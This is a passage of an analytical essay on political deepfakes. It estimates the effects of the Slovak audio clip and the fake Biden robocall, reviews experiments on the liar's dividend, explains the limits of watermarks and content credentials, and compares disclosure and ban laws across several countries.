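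De Nadal and Jančárik also point to many other reasons for Fico's win. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, and sympathy for Ukraine was fading. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. A recording about vote-rigging therefore matched what many listeners already thought, much as the Khan clip did. *Don't Panic Yet*, another Knight Institute paper, argues more generally that social, economic and personal factors shape voting more than AI-generated content does.

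This shows that Fico could have won without the clip. It doesn't show that the clip had no effect, and De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that it had none. They are sceptical of the argument that deepfakes matter little because few voters consume misinformation. Their reasons are that Slovaks have so little trust in the news and that nobody can see what circulates in private messages.

The clip is very unlikely to have decided the result. Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. To account for that lead, the clip would have had to move some 75,000 people directly from Šimečka to Fico. That is more than half of the roughly 130,000 views that a fact-checker counted on Facebook and Instagram, and some of those views must have come from people who already supported Fico. Telegram and email could have added many more listeners, so a decisive effect can't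 be ruled out. It is quite possible that the clip changed a few thousand votes, but no one has the data to check.

### How many votes the Biden robocall could have cost

New Hampshire is an easier case, because the number of calls can be bounded and the state published its turnout. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the robocall, told investigators that he sent it to 5,000 registered Democrats who had voted before, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). The calling company's records show 9,581 calls. Both figures fit the state's estimate of 5,000 to 25,000. In *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), Scanlan wrote that it was hard to know whether any recipients had stayed home.

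Take Kramer's 5,000 calls. Suppose that half the recipients listened to the message, and that 5 percent of the listeners had planned to vote and now did not:

5,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 125 lost votes

Democrats cast 121,152 ballots in the primary, according to AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024). 125 votes would be about 0.1 percent of that total. The two shares are guesses, but the estimate stays small over a wide range of values for them.

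| Calls | Share who listened | Share of listeners who stayed at home | Lost votes | Compared with turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 1% | 25 | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 5% | 125 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 20% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 5% | 625 | 0.5% |
| 25,000 | 100% | 20% | 5,000 | 4.1% |

The call did not change the result. Biden won with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024), which leaves about 42,000 ballots for everyone else. The call could have changed the winner only if it kept about 37,000 of a single rival's supporters at home, but the highest estimate is 25,000 calls.

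Turnout is a less precise test. Scanlan had predicted 88,000 Democratic ballots, and the actual figure was a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president seeking a second term. It isn't credible that the call kept 20,000 people at home, because about 141,000 would then have been planning to vote, 60 percent more than he expected. A loss of 125 votes would only have cut turnout from 121,277 to 121,152. Scanlan's forecast was wrong by about 33,000, and nobody predicts turnout well enough to notice 125 missing voters, or even 1,000.

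Experiments with ordinary robocalls suggest that the true number was low. In a large field experiment, Kling and Stratmann found that automated calls produced three extra votes for every thousand people called in the 2014 midterm elections. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* reports that an earlier experiment with automated calls from a credible source found no effect on either. If a call can discourage voters about as well as it can encourage them, 5,000 calls would prevent about 15 votes. A fake president might be more persuasive than a campaign recording. He might also be less persuasive because, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the listener has to believe that the president has phoned to ask them not to vote.

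Researchers could not ethically send such calls as an experiment, but they could study the ones Kramer sent. He emailed the calling company a list of names and numbers, and states record who voted, though not how. A researcher with access to both could compare the turnout of people who got the call with that of Democrats who had the same voting history but did not get it. An even better comparison may be possible. According to the FCC order, Kramer asked for about 25,000 calls and expected them to finish by 8:45 p.m., but the last one went out at 7:12. If the company stopped before calling everyone on the list, and the order of the list was unrelated to how likely people were to vote, those it didn't call would be close to a random control group.

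With 5,000 people called, about 250,000 other registered Democrats for comparison and roughly half of each group voting, such a study could reliably detect a fall in turnout only if it were about two percentage points or more, or at least 100 votes. It would probably detect the loss of 125 votes in the example, but not a loss of 15, which is three votes per thousand people called. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 400,000 people in each group, and the two groups together would include roughly everyone registered to vote in New Hampshire.

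Only the platforms know which accounts played a clip on social media, so outside researchers can't identify who heard the fake Wes Streeting recording. A fairly small effect on voters could have wiped out his majority. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) called for a rule that would make platforms give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Even with that data, researchers would have to link what people saw to whether and how they voted, and they can't look up individual votes because the ballot is secret.

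## Loss of trust, disclosure rules and later elections

Ajder's other worry in 2024 was that voters would stop believing real recordings. He told Anadolu in June that the danger for him was "a complete breakdown in trust in all media, whether it's real or not", The Express Tribune reported. People were starting to doubt genuine material because they knew deepfakes were possible. This loss of trust could happen even if no deepfake ever changed a vote, so the lack of evidence about votes doesn't count against his concern.

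### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is possible because listeners know that fakes exist. The tactic predates good voice clones. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that in 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

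In the best-known case of 2024, Donald Trump posted in August that nobody had been waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport and that her campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph. Thousands of people had been there, and news crews had filmed them. The case differs slightly from the one Chesney and Citron described, because Trump was belittling a rival's rally rather than escaping a scandal of his own. He still used the existence of deepfakes to deny a well-documented event.

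A denial can also fail. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed authentic footage of himself as AI-generated, arguing that samples of his voice were publicly available. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared the public's response to his denial with its response to an actual deepfake and concluded that the denial had deceived relatively fewer people.

### Experiments on false denials

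Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed participants a response they had written for the politician. One version said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around, and another blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, a control group saw no response. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

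Politicians gained support by falsely denying written reports. Pooled across the experiments, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when he blamed opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers in this field treat 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a denial.

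The results for video were weaker, with no significant effect in three of the four comparisons. The exception was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents, in an experiment just after the 2022 midterm elections. Greater familiarity with deepfakes may explain this gain, since the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22 to 8 percent in under two years. Stronger party feeling after the election or a different mix of participants might also explain it.

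It's also unclear how much of the dividend depends on deepfakes. In a separate experiment with written reports, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal did better by only 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians may simply gain from denying things, as they always have, although plain denials might work better now that people expect fakes.

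A newer experiment did find a dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician scored 4.39 with the deepfake claim and 2.97 with the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01.

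Those gaps are large, but the comparison makes the lie look more effective than it is, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed that it happened. The deepfake claim did make people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but the researchers estimated that this belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

Neither experiment supports a "complete breakdown" of trust. Schiff and colleagues found that false denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no significant effect compared with an apology. But participants saw only one or two denials in a single sitting, while Ajder was talking about the gradual effect of living among fakes. Neither experiment tested audio alone, the format he considered most dangerous. Audio may be easier to disown than video, as Fouts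 tried to do with the tapes.

In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the same three American researchers acknowledged that raising awareness of deepfakes could increase uncertainty and distrust. They also had some evidence that fact-checking a politician's denial could eliminate the liar's dividend.

### How watermarks and content credentials work

Ajder wanted mandatory disclosure of AI in election material, but did not think the risk in 2024 called for a ban. He favoured disclosure through watermarks and "digital nutrition labels", which Dudley-Nicholson and Rae likened to the metadata in photographs. Both can help people recognise fakes, and the labels, also known as content credentials, can help people prove where a genuine recording came from.

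A watermark is a signal in the AI-generated media itself. It can be a visible logo, which anyone with editing software can crop or blur. The generator can also add an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but matching software can detect. Heavy compression or re-recording may damage the pattern, and the software only detects patterns it was built to find.

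When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, every video carried a visible watermark and credentials in signed metadata, according to the company's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* (2025) reported that tools for removing the watermark spread within weeks. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told the site that OpenAI's safeguards were decent but that somebody else would eventually release a model without them.

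With content credentials, the camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the device and the edits, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The viewer's software checks the signature and computes the hash again. If someone has secretly changed the picture, the hashes won't match. Some Canon and Sony cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone support the system, according to Time.

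But anyone can delete the record, which leaves an ordinary file with no sign of tampering. Most social platforms strip it when a user uploads the file, KnowTechie reported. A reporter at The Verge who had covered the system for three years took weeks to realise that Sora videos had credentials, and had yet to see an AI label on one reposted to X, Instagram or TikTok. One fake security-camera video, of a man catching a falling baby, had almost two million views on TikTok. OpenAI may not even have attached the records consistently. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* found no records in watermarked Sora downloads.

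Wider use of credentials could also make people more suspicious of genuine recordings that lack them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though a detector has passed it. Suppose a detector checks 900 genuine political recordings and 100 fakes, and flags 80 percent of the fakes and, wrongly, 10 percent of the genuine recordings.

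- **Nobody signs.** 810 genuine recordings and 20 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes has a 2 percent chance of being fake.
- **Nine in ten genuine recordings carry a signature.** Only 81 unsigned genuine recordings pass, alongside the same 20 fakes, so the chance rises to 20 percent.

A politician would gain nothing by calling a signed recording fake, but could dismiss an unsigned one more easily than before. This is a problem for the "leaked" recordings Ajder worried about, because a whistleblower with a hidden phone may have no signing software, or may remove the signature to avoid being identified.

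Ajder told TechInformed that no detection tool "gets it right every time", and that he knew from his own work how hard it was to build one that stayed reliable. He was talking about fraud against companies, but election fakes pose the same problem, usually with less time to check. By June 2026, even Farid had begun to doubt his own abilities, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026).

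### The Munich accord

Technology companies had already promised to work on these measures voluntarily. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies announced an agreement on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The conference now lists 27 signatories, including Adobe, Meta, Google, OpenAI, TikTok, X and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was not among the original 20.

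*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. The companies that signed it promised to develop watermarks and signed metadata, assess their models, look for deceptive content on their platforms, and tell the public what they were doing. They conceded that no combination of these techniques could "fully mitigate risks". They did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the agreement largely symbolic.

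A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies had reported. 85 percent had given some information to a US senator who asked, but only 12 of the 27 answered the center's request. Across three opportunities to report, the companies addressed an average of 66 percent of their eight commitments. The center took their statements at face value, so the scores measure reporting more than performance. These findings fit the doubts Ajder had expressed about platform policies a month before the accord.

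The commitments ran only through 2024. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to label AI content. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI did publish plans to counter deepfakes in the midterms.

### Elections since 2024

Three days before Catherine Connolly won Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video imitated the evening news of RTÉ, the public broadcaster. A fake newsreader announced that Connolly had withdrawn, and a fake Connolly appeared to confirm it, according to EDMO Ireland, which monitors disinformation. Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* reported that people watched the video more than 30,000 times before it came down. Like the Biden robocall, it gave supporters a false reason not to vote for their candidate, and a call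 to the campaign could disprove it.

In the American midterms of November 2026, campaigns used AI openly and on a much larger scale. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported that more than 200 AI-made commercials had been identified. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, attributed more than 80 percent of the ads to Republican campaigns and their allies. One ad showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026).

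The election results don't fully support the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans lost badly, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results show that AI ads don't guarantee victory, but Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, as might Sadiq Khan when he was re-elected.

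Ajder's forecast that fake audio could become a more serious risk has little support so far. The most prominent fakes of 2025 and 2026 were videos. An exception, described by the blog RoboRhythms, was a radio ad by Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate in Massachusetts, that used a clone of Governor Maura Healey's voice. One reason may be that fake video improved. In 2024 a voice was much easier to fake than a moving face, but Farid called Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 big steps towards convincing video.

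The forecast isn't refuted either. Ajder said only that it "could" happen, the Connolly and Talarico videos also imitated voices, and fake phone calls and private voice messages leave less trace than television ads. In 2025 and 2026, Ajder does not appear to have publicly revisited his 2024 verdict on election deepfakes.

### Disclosure or a ban

One of the Talarico fakes is a good test of Ajder's advice because it was labelled. On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign organisation, posted a video of a synthetic Talarico. KEYT reported that the video included the words "AI GENERATED", though RoboRhythms described the disclosure as fine print. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the committee's spokeswoman said Democrats were panicking at hearing "James Talarico's own words".

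Supporters of a ban consider such a label inadequate. Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026) quotes the co-president of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, as saying there was "no realistic way" for voters to understand that they were seeing a fake. A viewer may miss small print, and someone can crop it out before reposting the video.

A label may not undo the harm even if viewers notice it. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which fakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected them, and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake scandal videos hurt an innocent politician's reputation and changed voting intentions, but fact-checks reduced the harm. This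 evidence is indirect because suspicion and later corrections differ from a clear label on the video, but it is still a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough for attack ads.

Dan found that the fake videos did similar damage whether their makers had used AI or ordinary editing, so AI bans and AI labels would both miss harmful videos made without AI. Disclosure would also have done little about the fakes that worried people most in 2023 and 2024.

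| Case | What mandatory disclosure could have done |
|---|---|
| Slovak recording | Little, because its maker stayed anonymous |
| Biden robocall | Little, because the caller was already faking his number |
| Streeting Gaza clip | Nothing, if a human impressionist made it |
| Personalised messages in Rajasthan | Told voters that the politician had not recorded them |
| Modi dancing memes | Made an obvious joke slightly more obvious |

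A ban has the same problem with anonymous fakes, although it lets prosecutors charge the makers if they find them. The choice between a ban and disclosure therefore matters most for campaigns that put their names on their ads. A broad ban on AI would stop these campaigns from using it to translate speeches or make harmless cartoons. Ajder was right to oppose that, but a narrower law could ban only realistic fakes of opponents saying or doing things they never said or did, and require disclosure for the rest.

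Adobe, Ajder's client, also co-founded the body that sets the standard for content credentials, according to the accord's *Progress Update*. Adobe's interest in a disclosure law is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. His argument against a blanket ban is sound regardless of that interest. His confidence in labels is harder to justify, because they depend on toolmakers, platforms and viewers all doing their part.

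### Disclosure law in Europe, America and Australia

The EU has come closest to what Ajder wanted. Its AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to add the marks. Ajder told TechInformed in 2024 that the act had done "a decent job" of sorting uses of AI by risk. *Synthetic Manipulation and Electoral Integrity* (2025) criticises the EU's separate law on social media platforms for focusing on illegal content and being weakly enforced.

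The United States had no federal rules on AI in political ads in the last weeks of the midterm campaign, Dale Leal reported. The Federal Communications Commission's ruling against AI voices in robocalls, issued after the fake Biden call, does not cover social media or campaign commercials. About half the states have laws on campaign deepfakes, and many require only disclosure. Texas has made it a crime since 2019 to publish a deepfake video intended to deceive and to hurt a candidate, but only within 30 days of an election. The Republicans posted their Talarico video almost eight months before the November vote. Bans also face constitutional challenges. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds.

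An Australian parliamentary inquiry that was under way when Ajder gave his interview recommended introducing restrictions on deepfake political ads before the 2029 election rather than rushing them through for 2025. Australians voted in May 2025 without a federal ban or labelling requirement for such ads.
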